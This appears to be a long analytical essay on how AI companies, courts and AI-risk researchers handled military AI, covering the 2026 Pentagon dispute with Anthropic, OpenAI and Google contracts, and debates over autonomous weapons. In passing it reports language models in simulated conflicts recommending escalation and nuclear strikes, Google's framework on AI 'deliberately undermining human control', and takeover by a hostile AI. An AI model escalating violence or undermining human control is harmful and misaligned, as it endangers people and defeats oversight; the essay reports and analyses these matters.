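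Campaigners in Geneva had often been accused of believing in science fiction, but Pentagon officials criticised Anthropic on other grounds. In January Hegseth had issued a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon dismissed Anthropic's limits as philosophical and "woke", according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), and President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. An executive deciding whether to mention autonomous weapons in February 2026 had to worry about being called a leftist, which could cost the company far more money than ridicule would.

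Anthropic says its designation as a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If it had cared only about contracts, it would have signed with the Pentagon. The effect on its reputation is harder to assess. The company says the designation damaged its reputation before a planned stock market flotation, but refusing the Pentagon may also have pleased employees and some customers. Anthropic's reasons for refusing may therefore have been partly commercial, even though it lost business.

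The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, and called the broad measures "illegal and baseless". The government had suggested that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, but she found that the company had no access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. This is the opposite of the danger in *Terminator 2*, where the machine will not shut down. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation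 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The agreements that OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its published rules in January 2024, but it had held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

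OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

The contract is weaker than the red line on weapons. One clause bars the military from using OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so the government cannot loosen the terms by changing its own rules. This helps only if today's rules require human control in the cases that matter. The Pentagon directive cited in the contract requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems, which is different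 from requiring human control.

OpenAI relies more on engineering. Its models run only in data centres, behind filters it controls, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. The argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle receive its targets from a model hundreds of miles away. The filters and the OpenAI staff who work with the military would then matter more than where the computers are.

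OpenAI's deal still drew a backlash. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that some customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he said looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI announced additional contract language on surveillance of Americans, including the use of personal data bought from commercial brokers. It announced no change to the clause on weapons.

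Google followed in April, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. According to Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful.

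Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter when news of the deal leaked, a number that later rose to about 1,000. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly called the terms "shameful". Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. One of Turner's colleagues said many staff did not know about the deal because the memo discussed military partnerships without acknowledging that Google had signed this one. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had since made protests harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

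The table sets out how the companies' positions on weapons have changed.

| Date | Company | Position on weapons | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | No weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people | A voluntary pledge, which Google could change |
| February 2025 | Google | No specific rule; benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Google's own judgement |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare with current models | A contract term with no technical enforcement |
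| February 2026 | OpenAI | No independent control of autonomous weapons where existing rules require a human | A contract term, with cloud-only use and OpenAI's own filters |
| April 2026 | Google | Models "should not" power autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Unenforceable, according to legal experts |

Google's silence in 2026 is one of the clearer cases of a company avoiding a military subject, at least with its own staff. It probably stayed silent because it had lost the Maven contract after protests and had just seen what could happen to a company that refused the Pentagon's terms. It could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

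### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The American military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

One of those tools was Maven, which Palantir now supplies. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, warnings nobody acted on, and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

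Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Trump's order would have allowed this, because it gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The public does not know whether Claude contributed to the choice of target in the Minab strike, and apparently neither does Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision. This is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see directly how the military uses its model.

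Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have ruled out this use. Maven was not an autonomous weapon if an officer approved each target, and in his 26 February statement Amodei had listed "operational planning" among the work Claude already did for the armed forces. In public arguments with the Pentagon and each other, the companies concentrated on fully autonomous weapons and said much less about software that recommends targets to people. Contracts explain this pattern better than embarrassment about *The Terminator* does. The military was already paying for help with planning and intelligence, and embarrassment would have made killer robots the harder subject to raise.

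### What the safety frameworks cover

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they look for in new models and what they will do if they find them. Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework on the day it withdrew the weapons pledge and described both changes in the same post.

The update covered security against model theft, procedures to prevent misuse, and "deceptive alignment", which Google describes as the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control". In a report on its practices for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Google also divides the framework's warning thresholds into misuse and deceptive alignment. The post does not list military use as a danger to test for and does not explain the omission.

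The term "misuse" might cover a terrorist who gets a model's help to build a weapon, but it is awkward for an army that uses the model under a contract, because the company has agreed to that use. Companies have instead dealt with armed forces mostly through usage policies and contracts, which set out what a customer may do but don't measure how well the model would do it.

An army can stay within its contract and still rely on a model that makes mistakes. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's doubts about autonomous warfare came from the company's own training and testing of Claude. The anonymous Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan saw "huge risks" in supplying general-purpose models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for military purposes. He thought today's models were too large and slow to run on a drone, but feared that later, more capable ones would reach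 the Pentagon on the same permissive terms.

Fear of sounding like science fiction is a poor explanation for the gap in Google's case. Of the dangers in the February 2025 post, a system that deliberately undermines human control is the closest to Skynet. Google explicitly added that danger to its framework on the same day it stopped promising not to build weapons.

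## How much attention did AI-risk research give to military threats?

Google wrote warning thresholds for misuse and for AI systems that undermine human control, but none for an army that trusts a model too much. AI-risk research had a similar gap. On the whole, the documents that guided the field contained a few pages on military threats, and very little of its grant money went to studying them. This limited attention needs a different explanation than complete neglect would.

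### What the guiding documents covered

For years, technical safety researchers took many of their problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues. The paper mentions military concerns in its introduction, then turns to five kinds of accident. An AI system might cause unwanted side effects, exploit loopholes in its reward, need more supervision than people can provide, try something dangerous while learning, or meet conditions unlike those it was trained on. The paper's usual example is a cleaning robot.

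"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot to illustrate its list of problems, but the last of them, distributional shift, also matters in war. It occurs when a system meets conditions that differ from its training data, so a targeting program trained in forests could misjudge vehicles in a desert. Anyone working on this problem in 2016 was doing research that an army would need, and a count of papers about weapons would miss that work. Still, a researcher who thinks only about cleaning robots has no reason to ask how an artillery officer with a minute to decide would handle a wrong answer from the program.

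Research on AI governance paid more attention to military threats from the start. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for the field in 2018. He made international security one of its main subjects and counted strategic instability among the large risks of advanced AI. He focused more on arms races and the balance of power than on particular weapons.

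By 2023 an introduction to AI risk could also cover weapons. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", written by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside and published that year by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, sorted the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. It discussed autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated warfare as parts of the race.

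Grey and Segerie's 2025 survey, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, went further. It gave autonomous weapons about six pages, compared with three each for biological risks and cyberattacks. Much of the discussion of weapons is about escalation. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, some shares fell to one cent and recovered within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to each other. Grey and Segerie fear that opposing weapons could set each other off in the same way, before anyone could intervene. A commenter on Charli Carpenter's blog had urged campaigners to take up a similar danger in 2012. Grey and Segerie also cite an experiment in which language models in simulated conflicts tended to recommend escalation and sometimes nuclear strikes.

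The two overviews categorize weapons differently, which probably affects what readers want to do about them. Hendrycks and his colleagues put weapons under an arms race, which suggests agreements between governments. Grey and Segerie put them under misuse, alongside bioweapons and malware, so a reader may think first of keeping drones away from terrorists, although armies own most of these weapons.

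Two international reports from 2026 covered military threats much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has eight sections on particular risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none on military AI. Its scope is general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and risks "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". That scope excludes a drone with a small program for recognising tanks, but would seem to include a language model that helps officers choose targets, which might come up under reliability.

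The people behind the report knew about the subject. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2017 letter to the UN about autonomous weapons, and Stuart Russell is a senior adviser. They also had to leave out many other topics. The 2026 edition is narrower than the previous one, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

The other report explicitly excludes military AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) appeared in November, led jointly by Zeng Yi, of Renmin University in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge. It calls military uses "an important part of AI safety governance" but states that "this report does not examine frontier AI in military settings". The only reason it gives is that this keeps to its research focus. It does cover catastrophic and existential risks, which it defines mainly as loss of control over highly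 autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

| Document | Date | Autonomous weapons | Other military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | Not among its five problems | A passing mention of military concerns |
| Dafoe's governance agenda | 2018 | Not a main subject | International security is a main subject |
| Center for AI Safety overview | 2023 | Discussed as part of an AI race | Cyberwarfare and automated warfare |
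| Grey and Segerie | September 2025 | About six pages, under misuse | Targeting advice and nuclear escalation, in the same pages |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | No section | No section |
| World Internet Conference | November 2026 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope, though "important" |

These six documents are prominent or recent, not a random sample. A student who read the standard introductions in 2023 or 2025 would have learned about autonomous weapons, but an official who relied on the two reports from 2026 would have needed to look elsewhere for a proper treatment of them. The documents can't show how many researchers worked on military subjects, or whether the field's attention rose or fell, because they had different purposes. A list of accidents for programmers and a survey of every risk would give military threats different amounts of space even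 if their writers cared equally about war.

### Where the money went

Grants are better evidence of a field's priorities than lists of dangers, because listing a danger takes little effort. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on "militarized AI" at the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre's think tank. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry dates the decision to September 2021. Experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe would look for confidence-building measures, which are steps rival governments can take to avoid starting a conflict by mistake.

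The grant came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, so its staff evidently considered military AI part of that subject. But the grant works out at only about $67,000 a year. According to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk, causes "like factory farming, catastrophic biorisks and AI safety" receive hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. That figure is rough, and it is unclear whether it applies to each cause or to all of them together. Open Philanthropy also paid for research centres whose staff study military AI among other things, so this grant wasn't all it spent on the subject. Even so, funding for military AI would have to be many times larger than this grant to be more than a very small share of the total.

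The same writer was mainly worried about nuclear security, where philanthropic funding had fallen from $50 million a year to $30 million. Research on AI in nuclear command belonged both to this shrinking field and to AI risk, which spent most of its money on other topics.

In May 2022 Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving money away, published *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022), an investigation of the whole subject written for donors. Ruhl's summary for Founders Pledge, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, describes the risks of AI-enabled warfare as "under-studied and under-funded". The summary gives no dollar figures, and anyone who tells donors where their money is needed has a reason to find neglect.

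According to Ruhl, the neglect was uneven. The largest organisations concentrated on humanitarian questions. Fewer people studied what he called strategic risks, such as officers trusting a machine's advice too readily or early-warning software making nuclear war more likely, and their work received even less money. In a diagram, he labelled some problems "flashy" and others "boring" but neglected. If he is right, work on the parts of military AI that least resembled a film received the least funding.

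He advised donors to pay for research on strategic risks and for confidence-building measures instead of a ban. Founders Pledge followed some of this advice by funding unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese about AI. Four years after the report, Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's head of research, looked back on it in *What happens when war gets automated?* He writes that the money for the talks bought "coffee, crullers, and conference rooms", and he connects the talks with the commitment by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The talks came before the commitment, but so did a lot of ordinary diplomacy, and Lerner offers no evidence about how much the talks contributed.

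The sums are still small. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, the fund behind this work granted $1.67 million to ten organisations in 2025, a total that covered nuclear weapons, biological threats, advanced AI and other dangers.

The campaign for a treaty also has a modest budget. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* records income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs between August, when the coalition began operating as an independent Swiss association, and December. The coalition had spent less than half of that by the end of the year. Five months of start-up accounts are a poor guide to a normal year, and the coalition's 301 member organisations have their own budgets.

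It is also hard to tell who pays for the campaign. Most of the money came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, as it had in 2023 according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024), and neither report lists the donors behind it. Some of those donors might also fund AI safety, in which case comparing the two causes would understate what the AI-risk community gave.

The Future of Life Institute is a bigger obstacle to a clean comparison. It has campaigned against autonomous weapons for longer than any other large AI-risk organisation. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show revenue of $45.4 million, 99% of it from one donor, and $26.7 million in grants to charities, but they do not divide the spending by subject. The ratio of weapons money to AI safety money depends heavily on whether the institute spent millions on work on weapons that year or almost nothing.

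### Two appeals to machine-learning researchers

In July 2024, a group mostly from Harvard Medical School presented *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Systems Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues observed that academic worry about AI had centred on cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and a hypothetical rogue AI. They thought researchers had paid relatively little attention to what armies and arms companies were already building.

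In their threat model, autonomous weapons are dangerous even when they work as intended. An army buys them to keep its soldiers off the battlefield. A government considering an attack then expects to lose money and machines but few lives, so it faces less opposition at home and starts wars more readily. Countries may also shoot at each other's robots more casually than they would shoot at soldiers, and these exchanges could escalate. The weaker side finds that destroying robots does not deter its enemy, and may attack the enemy's civilians instead.

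The last step is the most original, because it turns a supposed benefit of the weapons into a danger for people far from them. The argument is less convincing about how soon this could happen. Both armies in Ukraine use drones with some autonomy, and soldiers there still die in large numbers. Remotely piloted drones also keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, so part of the problem would remain even if every weapon had a human operator.

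They also described a threat to AI research itself. If better models win wars, governments will want to keep the models secret, restrict researchers' visas and draw universities into military work, as they did with nuclear science in the Cold War. This argument was well suited to researchers, who might care more about their visas than about an international treaty.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would have preferred that killer robots never exist, but they did not expect a ban. They argued that too many of these weapons already existed, and that countries tend to ban weapons that are both inhumane and "not very effective". Landmines are a partial counterexample. Armies found them useful and most countries still gave them up, but the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty banning them. The group also rejected controls on computer chips, because a drone can run on a small processor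 and Russia had fielded many such weapons despite sanctions. They wanted limits on how armies use autonomy and clear boundaries between civilian and military research. They also asked fellow researchers to tell policymakers and the public about militarized AI "short of AGI", meaning AI well below human-level general intelligence.

A larger group, now including Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, returned to the subject in May 2025. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), they paid much more attention to weapons that fail. For example, a developer might train a targeting model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment would improve its results on the European tests but could make it less accurate in the tropics, and people might not notice until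 a war started there. Or a system guarding a tense border might detect warning shots, misclassify them as an attack and recommend returning fire. Officers under pressure tend to accept such advice, even when they have the authority to reject it.

They insist that these risks are not theoretical, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. One of their examples is a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and one of the works they cite for it is a study of how drivers understand a self-driving car that has been fooled by a tampered stop sign. The analogy is reasonable because both cases involve the same kind of software, but the study doesn't describe a battlefield failure, and armies seldom publish reports of those.

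The group's main contribution is a definition of the systems they thought needed extra oversight. Such a system must depend on machine learning to work, in a way that gives it machine learning's usual weaknesses, and it must help select targets or apply force, whether or not a human is in charge. The definition covers Lavender, even though Lavender only advises a human, but not old radar-seeking weapons. The Red Cross, by contrast, counts some weapons with no AI as autonomous. The group lists 26 systems as examples and describes 14 of them as already deployed, including Lavender and Project Maven.

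This definition combines two subjects that campaigners and companies had mostly kept apart, and it focuses on an area where machine-learning researchers know things that diplomats don't. However, a very simple weapon that fires at anything warm would escape the extra oversight, even though it can kill civilians too.

They made five proposals:

- a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, and a ban or tight limits on AI advice about nuclear strategy;
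- international standards for testing these weapons, which a permanent but voluntary group of countries would keep up to date;
- a ban on "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers;
- legal rules on when a data centre, a model or a researcher that serves both civilians and an army becomes a lawful military target;
- public commitments by universities and companies on how they separate civilian from military research.

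AI researchers are least likely to have thought about the fourth proposal. Under the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action, so a company that serves a chatbot and a targeting system from the same building may have put its cleaners and technicians at risk. After the Geneva conference of November 2026, a voluntary group looks more achievable than a treaty that any one country can block. But the military powers that resisted binding rules there most need testing standards, and they might not join.

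Simmons-Edler and colleagues wanted AI researchers involved at every stage, from setting performance thresholds to checking weapons after deployment. They complained that defence officials had led the early work on regulation with little technical advice. They also argued that the existing ways of talking about the problem were not precise enough about how present systems behave. These included the humanitarian campaign's call for meaningful human control and the concern with existential risk from future AI.

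The 2024 paper influenced at least one part of the AI-risk community. Grey and Segerie cite it in most paragraphs of their pages on autonomous weapons. Their treatment of the subject is the most generous among the six documents, but it depends heavily on this one source, written largely by people whose main field is neuroscience and machine learning.

### Work that the agendas miss

The Future of Life Institute's work is the strongest evidence that AI-risk research did not generally neglect military threats. It includes the 2015 open letter, *Slaughterbots*, several policy papers, and a February 2026 statement on the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. In the institute's 2020 position paper, Jones calls autonomous weapons "a nascent catastrophic risk" and cheap armed drones a new category of weapon of mass destruction, which is close to the highest rating an organisation concerned with existential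 risk could give them.

Jones, however, accepted many military uses of AI as beneficial, including systems for "supporting and enhancing human decision making". At that point the institute largely approved of AI used to advise people, while warning about autonomous weapons that select human targets.

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre of the same institute describes a "strong impression" that parts of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding, doubted that the issue was important. He had never seen anyone argue against its importance in detail or in writing. The doubt is hard to measure because people seldom publish their reasons for not working on a subject.

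The Effective Altruism Forum's page for posts on the subject, *Autonomous weapon*, lists seven over about eight years. The most popular is a review of organisations that work on the long-term future. Two others are by one writer, who defends AI weapons in at least one of them. The list depends on someone having labelled each post, and it leaves out Ruhl's report, which appeared on the forum in 2022. This makes the count crude, but it is enough to show that the subject was never popular there.

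Some of the most relevant research appeared in a book chapter by Maas and colleagues (2023), who examined whether military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. They pointed out that its uses extend "far beyond controversial ‘killer robots’", from logistics to cyberwarfare. They considered swarms of autonomous weapons and the combination of AI with nuclear arsenals, and described six ways in which AI in or around nuclear command could make escalation more likely. Here, people from the AI-risk community were studying the "boring" problems that Ruhl had found so short of money. Policy groups did some work as well. The Center for AI Policy's *Report on Autonomous Weapons and AI Policy* warns that American public spaces are vulnerable to drones, and recommends research on cheap ways to detect them.

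Security institutes outside the AI-risk community made military AI part of their regular work. The latest yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has a chapter on AI. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin record that discussions of autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, and that the UN secretary-general published his first report on military AI as a whole. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* has a section on "Military AI and Autonomy", alongside sections on arms transfers and the connections between space systems and nuclear risks. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that relying too much on AI for decisions could lead to unintended fighting and leave diplomats too little time to stop it.

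A government that wanted advice on military AI could therefore get it, though more easily from a peace institute than from an AI safety organisation. The disarmament campaign has also moved towards uses of AI that look less like something from a film. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots widened its mandate from autonomous weapons to include AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, now describes autonomous weapons as the end of a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without consent.

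## Was the film the reason military threats got less attention?

AI-risk researchers gave military threats a few pages in their introductions and very little of their grant money. Fear of the Terminator comparison could explain this, but so could other things. The researchers may have considered autonomous weapons too small a danger, or even a good idea. They may have doubted that a ban would work, or left the subject to disarmament groups. Military secrecy could also have played a part, as could most AI researchers' limited knowledge of armies. Some critics think that constant talk of AI takeover, rather than reluctance to discuss it, drew attention away from weapons that armies already use.

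These explanations predict different patterns of neglect, and different answers when somebody asks researchers for their reasons.

| Explanation | What researchers should neglect most | What they should say when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the film | Armed robots and computers that control missiles | Little in public; embarrassment, if they are candid |
| The weapons matter little or do good | Weapons that could not kill millions | Estimates of deaths and benefits |
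| A ban would fail | Treaty campaigns more than research | Objections to the wording and enforcement |
| Disarmament groups have the job | Whatever those groups already cover | That it is somebody else's problem |
| Secrecy, ignorance or politics | Classified systems, and criticism of armies | That they lack knowledge, or need governments' goodwill |
| Takeover talk crowds weapons out | All present military uses, especially when takeover is in the news | Probably nothing, since they would not have noticed |

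One person could have had several of these reasons, and most of the people involved never explained theirs. The best record of what they thought is a discussion that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute started in November 2020.

### Aguirre's case for caring

Aguirre wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* for effective altruists, many of whom he suspected of thinking autonomous weapons unimportant. He began by separating weapons that people often lump together. He set aside cyberweapons, and also software that only helps a person plan or identify targets. He sorted the rest by what they attack:

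- people, whether to kill them or only to subdue them;
- crewed vehicles and military bases;
- other autonomous weapons and missiles.

He worried most about lethal weapons aimed at people. A machine built to destroy tanks will usually find a military target, and as far as he knew, nobody wanted to ban the automatic guns that defend ships. He proposed banning a few well-defined classes of weapon, starting with small drones like those in *Slaughterbots*, and negotiating rules for the rest.

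One of the three motivations Aguirre gave was that a weapons treaty would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's position paper made the same point that year, but Aguirre spelled out the parallels. In both cases rivals race, governments keep secrets, and the danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. He added that bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development deliberately leave military matters out of their work on AI so that members can agree. They therefore get no practice at the disputes that would matter most in a race to build AGI.

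Another was that some of these weapons are weapons of mass destruction, by which he meant that one person could use them to kill a great many people without an army. He thought a factory might eventually make small killer drones for $100 each. If delivery doubles the cost and half the drones fail, each death costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. The drones might fit in one shipping container.

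Aguirre's last motivation was the risk of war between great powers. An army wants to be able to predict what its own autonomous weapons will do. But an enemy that also has autonomous weapons can exploit any predictable behavior, so the army also wants its weapons to be hard to predict. Two such weapons could react to each other in ways nobody foresaw, and too fast for an officer to intervene.

He put rough numbers on this danger. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades ran from about 0.5% to 20%, and he thought such a war would probably kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons made it a tenth more likely, expected deaths would rise by between half a million and 150 million. The weapons might still save *N* soldiers in a war. But if they also raise the probability of a nuclear exchange by *Δp*, and the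 exchange would kill *M* people, then using them causes more deaths than it prevents on average when *Δp* × *M* is larger than *N*. With *M* at one billion and *N* at 50,000, an increase of more than one in 20,000 is enough.

### Bogosian's case against

Aguirre wrote that he had not seen the sceptical argument "made in any detail or in writing", but Kyle Bogosian had already published two essays defending the weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum. Aguirre read them only after finishing his own post.

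Bogosian wrote the first, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, in 2017, after the company founders sent their letter to the UN. He had served in a field artillery unit, and he disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the US Army. Philosophers objected that a machine cannot deliberate about killing. Bogosian answered that his unit had not deliberated much either. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates and passes an angle to the guns, and the crews shoot. Each person follows a procedure without stopping to decide whether the killing is moral.

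He also examined the fear that governments will start more wars if they lose machines instead of soldiers. In a paper he had written as an undergraduate, he assumed that civilians make up half of all casualties and found that robots would increase the total only if governments treated the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of a war. He thought casualties could rise or fall. He pointed out that remotely piloted vehicles would have the same effect, so banning autonomy alone would not remove the problem.

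He then considered whether a hostile AI might seize the weapons. He answered that a superintelligence could manipulate people, use biotechnology or build its own robots, so keeping autonomous weapons out of its reach would make little difference. This argument gives people who are very worried about takeover a reason other than embarrassment to ignore autonomous weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky had set robot armies aside for much the same reason ten years earlier.

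In *On AI Weapons* (2019), a much longer essay, Bogosian concluded that the weapons were more likely to be good than bad, though he thought neutrality was also reasonable. He worried that a campaign that mostly reached Western engineers would weaken democracies without affecting Russia and China. He also found it ironic that AI researchers who had condemned alarm about AGI were now condemning military AI "in a much more explicitly alarmist manner".

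Yet Bogosian considered accidents less important and less neglected than the danger that autonomous weapons could defend a ruler when soldiers would refuse. Members of the security forces had recently turned against governments in Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia, which machines that always obey would not have done. He supported a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. One of Aguirre's readers suggested that if such weapons made dictatorships more stable, this could be one of their most troubling consequences, because a lasting global dictatorship would probably itself be an existential catastrophe.

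### Where the two disagreed

Bogosian replied to Aguirre's post that small $100 drones fly only about 100 metres, and that models with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. He argued that people would hear the first explosions and stay indoors. Three years after *Slaughterbots*, he said he knew of nobody who was openly building such a weapon. Aguirre pointed him to the Turkish Kargu drone and said the film had been a warning about what could happen, like *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war.

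Bogosian and Aguirre were closer in their arithmetic on nuclear war than in their conclusions. Bogosian noted that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He also took the middle of Aguirre's ranges, a 10% chance of a war that kills four billion people, and found that raising the chance by a tenth, to 11%, would add 40 million expected deaths. He accepted that this would outweigh the lives saved, but he thought an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic.

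On those figures, the benefit disappears if the weapons make nuclear war even 0.2% more likely. No forecaster can measure an effect that small. Bogosian's case therefore depends on the weapons having almost no effect on the risk, or reducing it. He had a reason to expect a reduction, since a government that has lost only machines can accept compensation and back down more easily than one that has lost soldiers. By the end of the exchange he agreed that escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

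Many people in the AI-risk community could have come to share Bogosian's priorities without accepting his view of the weapons. *The Era of Global Risk*, which includes the chapter by Maas and colleagues, defines a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. Maas and his colleagues concluded that most, if not all, near-future autonomous weapons would probably not cause one on their own. At Aguirre's price, a million deaths would cost $400 million. A large army could afford that, but it would still have to build, move and launch the drones.

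This explanation fits the evidence fairly well. It accounts for the low priority of autonomous weapons in a field focused on risks that could kill millions, and the people who ranked those weapons low gave the reasons we would expect if it were true. It explains less well why so little money went to work on the risks of AI in nuclear command, where the possible death toll is enormous.

### What an unwritten consensus hides

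Bogosian was one person, but Aguirre had sensed doubts across whole parts of effective altruism. These doubts are unlikely to have come from two essays that Aguirre had missed. Most of the sceptics had presumably never written anything, and we can't assume they shared Bogosian's reasons.

An unwritten consensus is weak evidence for any explanation of why people hold it. People often don't write down their reasons even when those reasons are good, and they would be even less likely to admit to embarrassment in writing. If half of the sceptics had done Bogosian's calculations in their heads and the other half had been embarrassed by the association with killer robots, the forum would look the same. Bad reasons also go unchallenged when nobody states them.

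Each side also believed that the other had done no serious work. Bogosian wrote in 2019 that he knew of "no serious analysis" of whether the weapons would be a good development. When a reader asked whether he was dismissing everything Stuart Russell had written, he admitted that he had worded it badly. A year later Aguirre complained that he had never seen the case for the other side. People who had considered the question and found it trivial would probably have known the literature better, so it seems more likely that few people in the community had thought about it for long.

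Aguirre reported the reasons that sceptics had given him. Some thought the weapons would do good overall, and others thought they were inevitable or somebody else's problem. In a footnote he added a "more pernicious argument", that campaigning against the weapons would annoy the American government and reduce the community's influence on other matters. He did not report anyone saying that the subject sounded like *The Terminator*. This is some evidence that the film was not among their reasons, because Aguirre wanted to discredit those reasons and fear of a film would have been easy to mock. But people who were embarrassed by the comparison might have given him a more respectable reason.

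EA Forum readers did not shun the subject when Aguirre raised it. His post has a score of 101 from readers' votes, more than Bogosian's two essays combined.

### Doubts about a ban

Some readers agreed that the weapons were dangerous but doubted the remedy. One asked whether such a strong demand would make agreement harder, since a country could build autonomous weapons in secret more easily than nuclear or chemical ones.

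Readers of a copy of the post on another forum were blunter. One expected that a treaty would not improve either the military use of machine learning or the development of AGI, and feared that it would use up the goodwill of governments and companies. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from people doing science or selling services, in which case a treaty about war would be the wrong tool. He was also unconvinced by the requirement to keep a human "in the loop", because an army could comply by paying someone to sit in an office and press "confirm" all day. He wrote that a law against selling poison is easy to understand, but this was more like a law against fake news in social media feeds, where nobody can say exactly what is forbidden.

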